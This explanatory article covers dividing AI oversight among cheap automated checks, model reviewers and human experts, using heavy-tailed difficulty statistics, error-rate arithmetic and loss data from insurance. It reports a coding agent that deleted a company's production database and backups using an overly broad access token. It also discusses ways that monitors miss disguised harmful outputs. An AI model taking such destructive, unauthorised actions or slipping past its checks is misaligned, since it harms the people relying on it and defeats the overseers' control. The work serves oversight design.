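# Heavy-tailed difficulty and the division of AI oversight between cheap checks and expensive review

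## What does dividing oversight by difficulty involve?

Overseeing an AI system means examining its outputs and stopping or correcting the bad ones. An output may be an answer to a question, a change to a program, or a single action by an agent, which is an AI system that works through a task in steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A check is anything that returns a verdict on an output, whether a fixed rule, a small classifier, another AI model or a person. Dividing oversight by difficulty means sorting outputs among checks of different cost. A cheap automated check covers nearly all outputs, a stronger model reviews those that the cheap check leaves in doubt, and human experts review the few that remain. Each level of checking is called a tier.

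The arrangement assumes that most outputs are easy to judge and that a small, hard group carries most of the risk. But difficulty might be spread fairly evenly, leaving no small group to send to experts. Or the dangerous outputs might look easy, in which case the cheap check would pass them and no expert would see them.

### Why nobody reviews everything

The pressure is clearest in software. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced an AI reviewer for code changes, reported that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year and described developers who skim many changes because they lack the time to read them. After the company adopted the tool, the share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic sells the product, but its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, so reviewers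 had presumably been missing many problems worth commenting on.

Agents make the problem worse because each task involves many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents generate intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, which is usually called approval fatigue. Many users give up on approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised the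 agent rather than simply stopped supervising it.

In an invented example, a company's AI systems produce 100,000 outputs a day, 20 of them harmful. The company has three checks, also with invented prices, and its experts can carry out 100 reviews a day.

| Check | Cost per output | Cost of checking all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | $0.001 | $100 a day |
| Stronger model | $0.10 | $10,000 a day |
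| Human expert | $50 | $5 million a day |

Having experts review everything would cost $5 million a day, or $250,000 for each harmful output found, even if they caught every one. It would also require a thousand times as many expert reviews as the company can get. The difference in cost between AI and expert review can be smaller than in this table. The AI reviews in Anthropic's announcement cost $15–25 each on average and take about 20 minutes, so thorough AI reviews may need rationing too.

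The company could instead divide its experts' time equally among all outputs. Suppose an expert costs $50 an hour and the company pays for 100 hours. Each of the 100,000 outputs would then get 3.6 seconds of review. The 20 harmful outputs would get 72 seconds in total, and the rest of the time would go to harmless ones. Experts could not find subtle faults in 3.6 seconds, and they aren't needed to find obvious ones.

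*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also criticizes blanket oversight for appearing to scrutinize all cases equally while giving each one less scrutiny. It cites a 2025 experiment on covert misbehaviour by AI systems, in which sending selected cases to reviewers caught about 15 percent more of the misbehaviour than blanket oversight did, at a rate of one false alarm per hundred harmless cases. The experiment used an artificial setting, and production software may behave differently.

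Extra review can do harm if it tires the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, took 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard, and simulated a reviewer who judges the first 50 perfectly and then grows steadily less reliable. When an automated guard sent this reviewer every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent only 72% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the exact percentages mean little. Extra review would still do harm with any reviewer who tires fast enough, but only a human study can show how fast real reviewers tire.

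### Oversight as a question of quantity

Scalable oversight refers to techniques that let people assess an AI's actions even when the AI is very capable. Researchers who use the term often have in mind a system so advanced that its actions have properties no human could understand. That problem is different from a reviewer lacking the time to judge an output they could otherwise judge.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the first position is more central. People could understand any particular action an AI takes if they investigated it for long enough, but an AI takes too many actions for them to do this for every one. On this view, an oversight technique should help people reach better verdicts in the same amount of time. Whoever runs the system has to decide how much time to spend on each action, and that determines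 how subtle a bad action can be before it escapes notice.

Shlegeris grants that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" disappears if judging one action would consume more than the project's entire budget. The argument concerns early models that are powerful enough to transform the world without being much smarter than people. It seems implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if the whole project scrutinized it, but very plausible that it would go undetected in the few minutes of review it actually gets. Speed matters separately from volume, because a process can deliver enough verdicts per day but deliver each one too late, leaving agents idle while they wait for approval.

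*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) is less optimistic. It argues that AI systems can take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate stays the same. Once the systems' tasks exceed that difficulty, people need AI help to evaluate them at all. The two views are compatible, since one describes models near that point and the other describes what happens later. But the value of the expert tier depends heavily on which one applies, because sending a case to an expert is worth $50 only if the expert, given time, usually gets it right.

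### Four quantities that come apart

"Hard cases" is an ambiguous phrase, and a system that sorts outputs by difficulty needs to specify which difficulty. Four quantities are involved.

Difficulty of solving is how unlikely a given solver is to complete a task in one attempt, or how long a skilled person needs for it. The AI evaluator METR measures it by human time. Difficulty of judging is how likely a given check is to reach the wrong verdict on an output. Stakes are the harm done if a bad output gets through. Cost of review is the money or time needed for one verdict.

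A deletion command from April 2026 shows how much these can differ. PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media, the agent ran into mismatched credentials in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It then used an access token with very broad permissions to delete a storage volume at the hosting provider with a single command. The volume held both the production database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

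Writing that command took no skill, and neither did judging it, for anyone who knew what was on the volume. A review would have taken a minute. But the stakes were high, and a system that reserved human attention for long or intricate work would have let the command through.

The opposite case is just as common in Turan's collection, which includes twelve commands that look alarming but are harmless. One is `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes a folder of software libraries that a developer can download again. A person would also use `rm -rf` to wipe a disk, so a check that reacts to the text alone will either stop both commands or pass both.

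Anthropic describes a third combination, in which a change was easy to write and quick to read but hard for a person to judge until an AI reviewer had checked it. An engineer made a one-line change to a live service, the kind that normally gets quick approval. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, the part that establishes who a user is. The engineer said they would not have caught the fault alone, though it was obvious once pointed out. The difficulty of judging an output always depends on both the output and the check, and a hint can change it completely.

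Judging is usually easier than solving. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Leike treats the asymmetry as a general principle, which also explains why spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in. He admits there are exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. Forgery is a worrying exception for oversight because the forger is trying to make a bad output resemble a good one.

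High stakes seem to be rare among agents' actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At the invented company, the same share would be 800 outputs a day, eight times what its experts can review, so even a rule as simple as "a human approves anything irreversible" would exceed their capacity. The 0.8% figure calls for some caution because Claude did the classifying and saw each call in isolation, so it would miss any harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking steps. In the same sample, humans were less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex work may come from experienced users who grant more independence.

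Knowing exactly which outputs are bad would not be enough to decide what to review first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying its estimated chance of being wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone and ranking by the full score both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 errors in the first queue and about 102 in the second.

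The second queue also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because severe errors in this test tended to be hard to correct. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what a reviewer can do with a bad output. Park and colleagues credit a review only when it repairs the output, but someone supervising an agent can often refuse the action, so it hardly matters whether the action could have been fixed.

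### What a heavy tail is

The benefit of giving some cases more attention than others depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares human heights with the populations of American towns and cities. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Heights cluster around a typical value, whereas most towns are small and a few cities are enormous.

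Giving every output the same review time would be tolerable if the time needed to judge an output varied as little as people's heights do. But if it varied as widely as city sizes do, equal time would be far too much for most outputs and far too little for some.

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as that value increases. If one output in ten takes more than an hour to judge, then under an exponential distribution one in a hundred takes more than two hours, and one in ten billion takes more than ten. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, one in a hundred might take more than ten hours, so an overseer has to plan for cases that could be ignored under the exponential one.

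The best-known heavy tails are power laws, in which the probability density at size x is p(x) = C·x^(−α), where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller tail exponent α makes the tail fall off more slowly, so extreme cases are more common. Newman finds values of α between 2 and 3 for most power laws in nature. The share of cases larger than x falls off with the exponent α − 1, so an exponent reported as 2.5 in one paper and 1.5 in another may describe the same curve. The ten-hour example above has α = 2. Whether the difficulty of AI tasks follows a power law and whether harm does are separate empirical questions.

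### Error rates

Describing how well a check works takes four more terms.

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad before any checking. At the invented company it is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%.

The false negative rate is the share of bad outputs that a check lets through. A check that misses 5 of 20 bad outputs has a false negative rate of 25%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a check flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. At the invented company, the same rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day for experts who can review only 100 cases a day. Since only 20 of the day's outputs are harmful, at least 98% of the flags would be false even if the check caught all 20. This happens because the base rate of harmful outputs is low, and the same check would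 look excellent if half the outputs were harmful.

Many checks attach a confidence score to each verdict. Calibration is how closely those scores match the rate at which the verdicts are right. A check that gives 1,000 verdicts at 90% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 900 of them are right, and overconfident if only 700 are. Calibration matters for tiers because the confidence score often determines whether a case goes up to the next one.

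Lowering one of the two error rates usually raises the other, because a stricter threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more good ones. On Turan's 125 actions, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one too. Turan had filled the set with ambiguous and disguised commands, so the trade-off should be less severe on ordinary traffic.

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which outputs are bad. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as three different reviewers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. These reviewers were simulated, and people might agree more or less than they did. But the same guard would get quite different error rates if it were scored against the cautious labels rather than the pragmatic ones.

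## Is the difficulty of tasks heavy-tailed?

One way to measure how hard a task is for an AI model is to have the model attempt it thousands of times and calculate its success rate, p. The model needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, which is ten attempts if p is 0.1 and 10,000 if p is 0.0001. Difficulty is heavy-tailed on this measure if a small share of tasks need vastly more attempts than the rest.

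The most direct evidence that some sets of tasks are like this comes from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all of k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.1, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time and a hundred all fail about 0.003% of the time. But earlier researchers averaged over whole sets of problems and found that failures declined much more slowly, following a power law, in which ten times as many attempts reduce failures only by some constant factor, such as two. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in the same data, with an exponential decline on each problem and a power law in the average.

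### Where the power law comes from

Suppose that 10% of problems have success rates below 1 in 100, 5% have rates below 1 in 1,000, and 2.5% have rates below 1 in 10,000. After a few hundred attempts per problem, the model has solved nearly all of the other 90%. After a few thousand, it has also solved about half of the hardest 10%, and the next tenfold increase in attempts halves the remainder again. Once the number of attempts is large enough for a given problem, the chance that it remains unsolved falls exponentially, but there is always a smaller group of harder problems that the model has barely begun to solve.

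The general derivation is short. Let the density of success rates near zero be f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1−p)^k f(p) dp.

When k is large, only problems with a very small p still contribute, and for those (1−p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Substituting z = pk, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, do, gives

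C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

The integral Γ(b) doesn't depend on k, so the failure rate falls as k^(−b). In the example above, b is about 0.3, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half.

Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for −log(pass@k), where pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When failures are rare, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the failure rate. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−b), then the density of success rates p must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. So if the power law in the average really continues, we can infer the shape of the difficulty distribution at its hard end.

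Difficulty can vary between problems without being heavy-tailed. If success rates were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the average failure rate after k attempts would eventually fall exponentially, because every attempt would have at least a 10% chance of success. If they were spread evenly from zero upwards, it would fall as 1/k.

### What the mathematics data show

The mathematics data cover 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each made 10,000 independent attempts at every problem. The fitted exponent b rose from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted the success rates directly with a Kumaraswamy distribution, which behaves like a power of p near zero. They had to add a parameter for the highest success rate, because many of the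 models reached only about 0.01 or 0.1 even on their easiest problems.

In another of the paper's datasets, the model succeeded at least once on every item within the sampling limit. That dataset lacked the tail of nearly impossible items, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

The Pythia exponents are very small. A problem with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, and the share of problems with success rates below x is proportional to x^b. The share needing more than t attempts on average is therefore proportional to t^(−b). In Newman's notation, the exponent is α = b + 1, which is 1.19 to 1.37 for Pythia, well below the usual range for power laws in nature. When b is 1 or less, the mean of 1/p is infinite, because the integral of p^(−1)·p^(b−1) diverges at zero. Any real collection of solvable problems has a finite mean, but a few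 of the hardest problems largely determine that mean, and it keeps growing as the collection grows.

Meir and colleagues analyze how this affects a solver that finishes each problem before starting the next. When b is below 1, the number of problems solved grows only as t^b, where t is the total number of attempts, because the solver keeps getting stuck. They propose trying every problem once, discarding the solved ones, and repeating with the rest. On a set of real software issues, this solved as many problems as finishing each in turn, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. An overseer who settles each case before moving to the next has the same problem, and other cases have to wait.

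### How far to trust the exponents

The theorems describe what happens as k goes to infinity, but the data stop at 10,000 attempts. By the fitted curve, the smallest Pythia model solves only about 26% of the problems by then, so failures are still common and the approximation behind the theory doesn't yet hold. The largest model solves about 87%, which is much closer to the conditions the theory assumes but leaves only about 16 problems in the far tail.

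Fitting methods are another source of error. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, simulated problems with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and found that the earlier way of fitting the distribution put too much weight on the hard end. The exponents from 0.194 to 0.370 don't have this flaw, because they were fitted directly to the measured averages. But Kazdan and colleagues criticize that approach too, because it can fit an early trend instead of the slower one that eventually takes over.

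Singh and Singh (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They prove that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates, however many problems the benchmark contains. They construct two distributions, one with a power-law tail and one without, that produce identical success counts at 64 attempts per problem. In their example of Meta's Llama-3-70B model on MATH, an evaluator with 16 attempts per problem could conclude only that the model's failure rate after 1,000 attempts was between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to 3.1% to 3.2%.

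The Pythia result still stands, because 10,000 attempts per problem measure the failure rate directly up to k = 10,000. But the result supports only "roughly a power law over the range tested", and anything beyond that range is an assumption. For oversight, that range probably matters more than the limit of large k, because nobody will run a check a billion times on one output.

Singh and Singh also analysed four 10,000-attempt datasets from Llama 3 models. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems.

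| Model and benchmark | Problems | Never solved in 10,000 attempts | Failure rate after 16 attempts | Failure rate after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 128 | 2 | 33% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 128 | 2 | 19% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 127 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 140 | 87 | 84% | 71% |

The MATH results look like the gradual tail of the Pythia data, with several problems at each level of difficulty. On GSM8K, 126 of the 127 problems have success rates above 20%, and the remaining one has a rate of 0.13%. A straight line through GSM8K's two failure rates on logarithmic axes would have an exponent of 0.32, much like Pythia's, but this reflects one hard problem rather than a power law. The smooth distribution that Kazdan and colleagues recommend also misses this problem, and underestimates the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by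 a factor of more than 85. On most CodeContests problems, the model never succeeded, and we can't tell from the data whether their success rates are one in a million or zero.

If the difficulty of judging followed the GSM8K pattern, tiered oversight would be ideal, because a cheap check would settle nearly every case and an expert would see only one in 127. Under the CodeContests pattern it would fail, because the hard group would be 62% of the total. The gradual tail falls somewhere in between, and it is harder to divide than the phrase "a few hard cases" suggests because it has no natural boundary between easy and hard. With b = 0.3, a tier that could handle cases ten times as hard as the tier below would settle only about half of what reached it. A heavy tail is therefore not enough to make tiered oversight work well. It works best when the hard cases are rare and clearly separated from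 the rest.

### The tail belongs to the task and the solver together

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, models the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. One of its parameters controls how many problems have failure rates close to 1, and that parameter is the exponent of the power law. An extra factor allows for problems that the language model will never solve. Fits to several language models on coding and mathematics benchmarks gave an exponent of about 0.35.

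That agrees well with Schaeffer and colleagues, but both papers draw on the same large collection of repeated attempts, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Meir and colleagues collected new data and measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They couldn't report an exponent for the two stronger models they tested, because those models solved almost every problem within a few rounds. The tail was visible only with the weaker model, even though the problems were the same.

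*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers an explanation using a linear model that can be solved exactly. Each case's unpredictability is drawn from a distribution in which a few cases are extremely unpredictable. Some cases are nearly hopeless for a trained model because they are unpredictable in themselves, and their failures fall as k^(−β), where β depends only on the task. Others are nearly hopeless only because the model hasn't learned enough, and their failures fall as k^(−γ), where γ grows as training reduces the model's error. At large k, the term with the smaller exponent dominates. Training therefore steepens the observed curve until its exponent reaches β. Further training still lowers the number of failures but no longer changes the slope.

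Levi found the same rise and plateau in two small experiments. In one, a simple classifier learned from images that people had labelled inconsistently. In the other, a small language model learned grade-school mathematics from a larger one, using between 10 and 6,309 worked examples. Neither model is close to a frontier model, and Levi acknowledges that a stronger model might move the plateau itself by making the whole task simpler. The rising Pythia exponents fit the theory, but those models also differ in size.

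Which cases are hard depends partly on the model checking them. A tail measured with last year's checking model is little help in predicting where this year's model will fail, so an overseer has to repeat the measurement whenever a tier changes.

### What a tail would do to repeated checks

These results suggest how repeated cheap checks might perform, though only by inference. Each run of a check on a bad output can be treated as an attempt, and catching the output as a success. If the runs are independent and the chance of being caught varies across bad outputs with a tail of b = 0.3, ten times as many runs would only halve the misses. Cutting the misses to a tenth would take about 2,000 times as many runs.

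Suppose that running the $0.001 check ten times on every output costs the invented company $1,000 a day and misses eight of the 20 harmful outputs. A hundred runs would cost $10,000 and miss four, and a thousand would cost $100,000 and miss two. For the price of a hundred runs, the company could have the stronger model review every output once.

False alarms are another drawback of repetition. Someone solving a mathematics problem can discard wrong attempts without harm, but an overseer who acts whenever any run raises a flag also acts on every run's false alarms. If each run independently flags 1% of harmless outputs, a hundred runs will together flag 63% of them.

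Taking a majority vote would keep false alarms down, but it fails on the cases that matter, where a single run usually misses the bad output. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that the majority answer settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If a check catches a particular bad output in 40% of single runs, a majority vote of 101 runs has only about a 2% chance of catching it.

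It is also optimistic to assume that repeated checks are independent. A fixed rule or an ordinary classifier returns the same verdict every time, so repeating it catches no new errors. Levi's 2024 paper shows that a model in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated produces much the same curves as a tail of hard problems. The mathematics data avoid this ambiguity because the attempts were independent and each problem's success rate was visible. An overseer who sees only a total miss rate can't tell whether the misses come from unusually hard outputs or redundant checks, but in either case running the same check again is a poor use of money.

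Changing the method may work better than repeating it. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split programming problems into separate functions, write each function several times and test the combinations. With 5,000 tokens per problem, it solved 18% of a benchmark, against 29% for a model with standard training. With 500,000 tokens, it solved 48%, against 44%. The gain is modest, but it appears only at large budgets, where the remaining problems are the ones that repeated attempts rarely solve.

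### Human time and item difficulty

An overseer pays experts by the hour, so METR's measure, the time a skilled person needs, is closer to the actual cost than the number of attempts is. Human times may follow a different distribution from attempts. The main alternative to a power law is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

Log-normal and power-law distributions can arise in different ways. A log-normal appears when many independent factors multiply, for example when unfamiliar code, a vague request and slow tests each lengthen a job by some percentage. Decugis and colleagues show that a power law in repeated attempts means that the logarithm of the number of attempts needed follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. They suggest picturing a task as having several kinds of difficulty, the worst of which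 determines how hard the task is.

Both distributions are heavy-tailed, and they can look the same where most of the data are. Suppose half of all tasks take more than an hour and a tenth take more than ten hours.

| Share of tasks taking more than | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 100 hours | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.006% | 0.4% |

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line and the log-normal bends downwards. But in a set of 128 tasks, we would expect about one task over 100 hours under the log-normal and about three under the power law, which is far too small a difference to tell them apart. Good fits from the Beta and Kumaraswamy distributions don't help either, since both families have a power-law tail built in. The distinction still matters for budgeting, because the log-normal has a mean of about five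 hours, which someone could plan around, while the power law here has b = 0.7 and therefore an infinite mean.

Data on how long tasks take people also depend heavily on the collection method. If annotators sort tasks into bands and the top band is "more than four hours", the labels don't show how times are distributed above four hours, which is the part that matters most here. If an evaluator picks tasks to cover every length from minutes to days, the distribution reflects the evaluator's choices rather than the work people actually have.

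Item-response models, which exam designers use, put solvers and tasks on one scale. In the simplest version, a solver of ability θ completes a task of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d−θ)), so a hard task takes roughly e^(d−θ) attempts. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the number of attempts follows a log-normal distribution. If the share of tasks above difficulty d falls as e^(−bd), the number of attempts follows a power law with exponent b. Difficulty scores with few extreme values can therefore correspond to a very wide spread in the work required.

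This simple version also implies that every hard task is easier by the same factor for a better solver, which would leave the exponent unchanged. But the Pythia exponents nearly doubled between the smallest model and the largest. Perhaps the larger models improved most on the hardest problems, in which case one number per task isn't enough to describe difficulty. Or perhaps the smaller models' curves hadn't reached the tail.

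### From solving to judging

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power law arises partly because benchmark makers choose problems with a spread of difficulty that is neither too easy nor too hard, and because researchers pay more attention to benchmarks that produce interesting patterns. Everyday work presumably includes many more easy tasks, which reduce the share of hard tasks without changing how the tail falls off. If a company handles 99 trivial tasks for each one resembling a MATH problem, the share of its tasks above any given level of difficulty in the tail is a hundredth of the share in MATH, but the exponent is the same. Selection therefore distorts estimates of how many hard cases there are more than estimates of how extreme they get.

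Evidence that the difficulty of solving tasks is heavy-tailed gives much weaker support for the same claim about judging them. The solving experiments marked each attempt with reference answers or automated tests, so an answer to a problem that takes a model 10,000 attempts is as quick to mark as an answer to one it solves immediately. These benchmarks therefore have a heavy tail in solving difficulty and practically none in judging difficulty. Meir and colleagues extend their theory to imperfect marking, but they describe the marker with one false negative rate and one false positive rate, which leaves out the possibility that some outputs are much harder to judge than others.

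Levi's image experiment comes closest to measuring judgment. It used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled the same small pictures, and Levi treated their disagreement as a sign of difficulty. People agreed on some pictures and disagreed widely on others, and failures fell roughly as a power law. But Levi generated the experiment's targets from a bell curve fitted to each picture's labels, so the result is partly simulated. Labelling small pictures is also very different from deciding whether a code change is safe.

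For an automated check, a company could measure the distribution directly by running the check 10,000 times on each of 100 outputs that it knows to be bad. At $0.001 a run, this would cost $1,000. The theorem of Singh and Singh explains why each output needs so many runs, since a few runs on each of a million outputs would give a precise average but almost no information about the tail. Repeating the check would be useful only if its results had some randomness. The measurement would also cover only the kinds of bad output that the company already knows about, and the company would need separate data on harm to find out whether the hardest ones to catch are also the most harmful.

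Human reviewers can't judge the same output 10,000 times, so the practical measure of difficulty for them is how long they take to reach a sound verdict. An average, such as the 20 minutes Anthropic gives for its AI code reviews, doesn't show whether there is a tail. Full records of review times would help, but they would probably understate the tail. If a case needs ten hours and the reviewer has only ten minutes, the reviewer will approve or reject it after ten minutes, and the log will show an ordinary review.

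## Are the outputs that are hard to judge also the dangerous ones?

Sending the hardest cases to experts does little for safety unless those cases are also dangerous. An output's stakes depend mostly on what it can affect, such as a hobby project or a company's customer records, and they can be high or low whether the output is easy or hard to judge.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | A reminder about a meeting | A command that deletes a company's only copy of its customer database |
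| Hard to judge | Advice on which of two similar software libraries suits a hobby project | A conclusion that unusual network traffic is not an intrusion |

A router is the rule that decides which outputs go up a tier. A router that considers only the cheap check's uncertainty will send both hard cases to an expert and leave the deletion to the cheap check. That check will usually be right about deletions, but a rare mistake could be very expensive. If the check gives a deletion a 99% chance of being safe and a wrongful one would cost $1 million, the expected loss from trusting the check is $10,000. If it gives the hobby project advice a 60% chance of being right and bad advice would waste $10, the expected loss is $4. The router would still send the advice to an expert for a $50 review and let the deletion through.

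Such a router would also miss some hard, high-stakes cases. A competent intruder makes network traffic look normal, so the cheap check may label it normal with high confidence.

In security work, outputs that are harder to judge are probably also more dangerous, because attackers try to hide the most harmful things. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from computer occupations by how much harm could increase if an expert used a language model for them. Roughly three quarters of the high-risk tasks involved cybersecurity. All six models agreed that missing an intrusion when monitoring a network could cause severe harm, and subtle errors in this task can escape human review until it is too late. There is less reason to expect this link in work where nobody is hiding anything.

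### The case for concentrating the cost

A router could sort by stakes instead. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that this would make very expensive safety measures affordable. The usual objection to such measures is that a developer who pays for them will lose business to one who doesn't. Gooen's first premise is that this objection assumes the developer pays the extra cost on every action. If the measures make an action cost 100 times as much but apply to only 0.1% of actions, then 1,000 actions cost 1,099 units instead of 1,000, or about 10% more.

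The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the share of actions treated this way. At 1%, the bill doubles. Chawla and colleagues' models rated 74 of the 609 tasks, or 12%, as high-risk, and treating 12% of actions this way would multiply the bill by 13. But the 12% counts each kind of task once, however often people give it to an AI system, and Chawla and colleagues found that high-risk tasks make up very little of the use of Anthropic's Claude.

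The second premise is that catastrophic risk comes from a small fraction of tasks, which Gooen puts at less than 1%. He accepts that risk might instead be spread too widely for anyone to concentrate the safe systems where they are needed, but he doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort.

Someone also has to pick out the critical tasks in advance. Gooen thinks that some are fairly obvious, such as developing frontier models or migrating a major corporate database, and that if a company offered expensive agents, customers would choose them for their most important work. But when critical tasks have to be recognized one at a time, even a low rate of false alarms adds a lot of expense. If the sorting wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions, about 11 in every 1,000 actions get the expensive treatment instead of one, and the bill more than doubles.

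His other suggestion is to design the work so that critical actions can happen in only a few places. Companies already do this when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit requests. This seems more promising because it doesn't depend on recognizing dangerous outputs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could do so only because its access token allowed it. If deleting a volume had required a separate credential, every deletion would have gone through the same checkpoint, however ordinary the command looked.

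The last premise is that spending more makes the system safer. Gooen suggests spending the extra money on additional safeguards while the system runs, or on models that developers have vetted more heavily or built to be more transparent. He doesn't estimate how much safer the result would be. With the tail of b = 0.3 used earlier, for example, running the same check 100 times would still leave about a quarter of the misses.

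One reader of the post asked what the "top n% of tasks" were ranked by. If it was risk, developers already run classifiers on every prompt, and if it was the model's capability, they already apply fewer controls to weaker models. The reply was that tasks were ranked by how much depends on them, so work on a production database would count, and work on one belonging to a nuclear weapons programme would count even more. That answers the objection, because existing classifiers mainly refuse openly dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and a database migration contains nothing for them to refuse. But both examples are easy to rank, and a company would have to draw its line among much more ordinary tasks.

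### How concentrated losses are in other fields

Insurers and banks have recorded losses for much longer than anyone has recorded harm from AI. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail exponents from many of these records. The exponents describe the share of losses above a given size, as b did for repeated attempts.

| Kind of loss | Tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Operational losses in eight lines of banking business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
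| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |

With an exponent of 0.7, losses ten times as large are about a fifth as common, so the larger losses add up to more than the smaller ones. Over a long record, the sum of all losses is on average only about three times the largest single loss. As with repeated attempts, an exponent of 1 or less means the average may keep rising as the record grows, so a company can't safely budget from its past losses. The banking figures are the least certain of these. Six of the eight exponents were below 1, but only two significantly so.

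Other studies of cyber losses found similar exponents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per breach. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated from insurance claims that each tenfold increase in the size of an event makes it 5 to 7 times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.7 and 0.85. They extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the largest catastrophe of 2020–2024, costing $100–250 billion, would occur about once every 206 years. That forecast depends on the power law holding for events far larger than any recorded.

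Maillart and Sornette explain their exponent by the sizes of organizations. A few organizations are far larger than the rest, and the largest possible breach grows faster than the organization does, so one ten times as large can lose about 20 times as many identities. Much of the variation in harm therefore comes from where a breach happens, which an overseer can know before seeing any output. This supports Gooen's idea of confining critical work, since a company can list its largest stores of sensitive data more easily than it can recognize every dangerous command.

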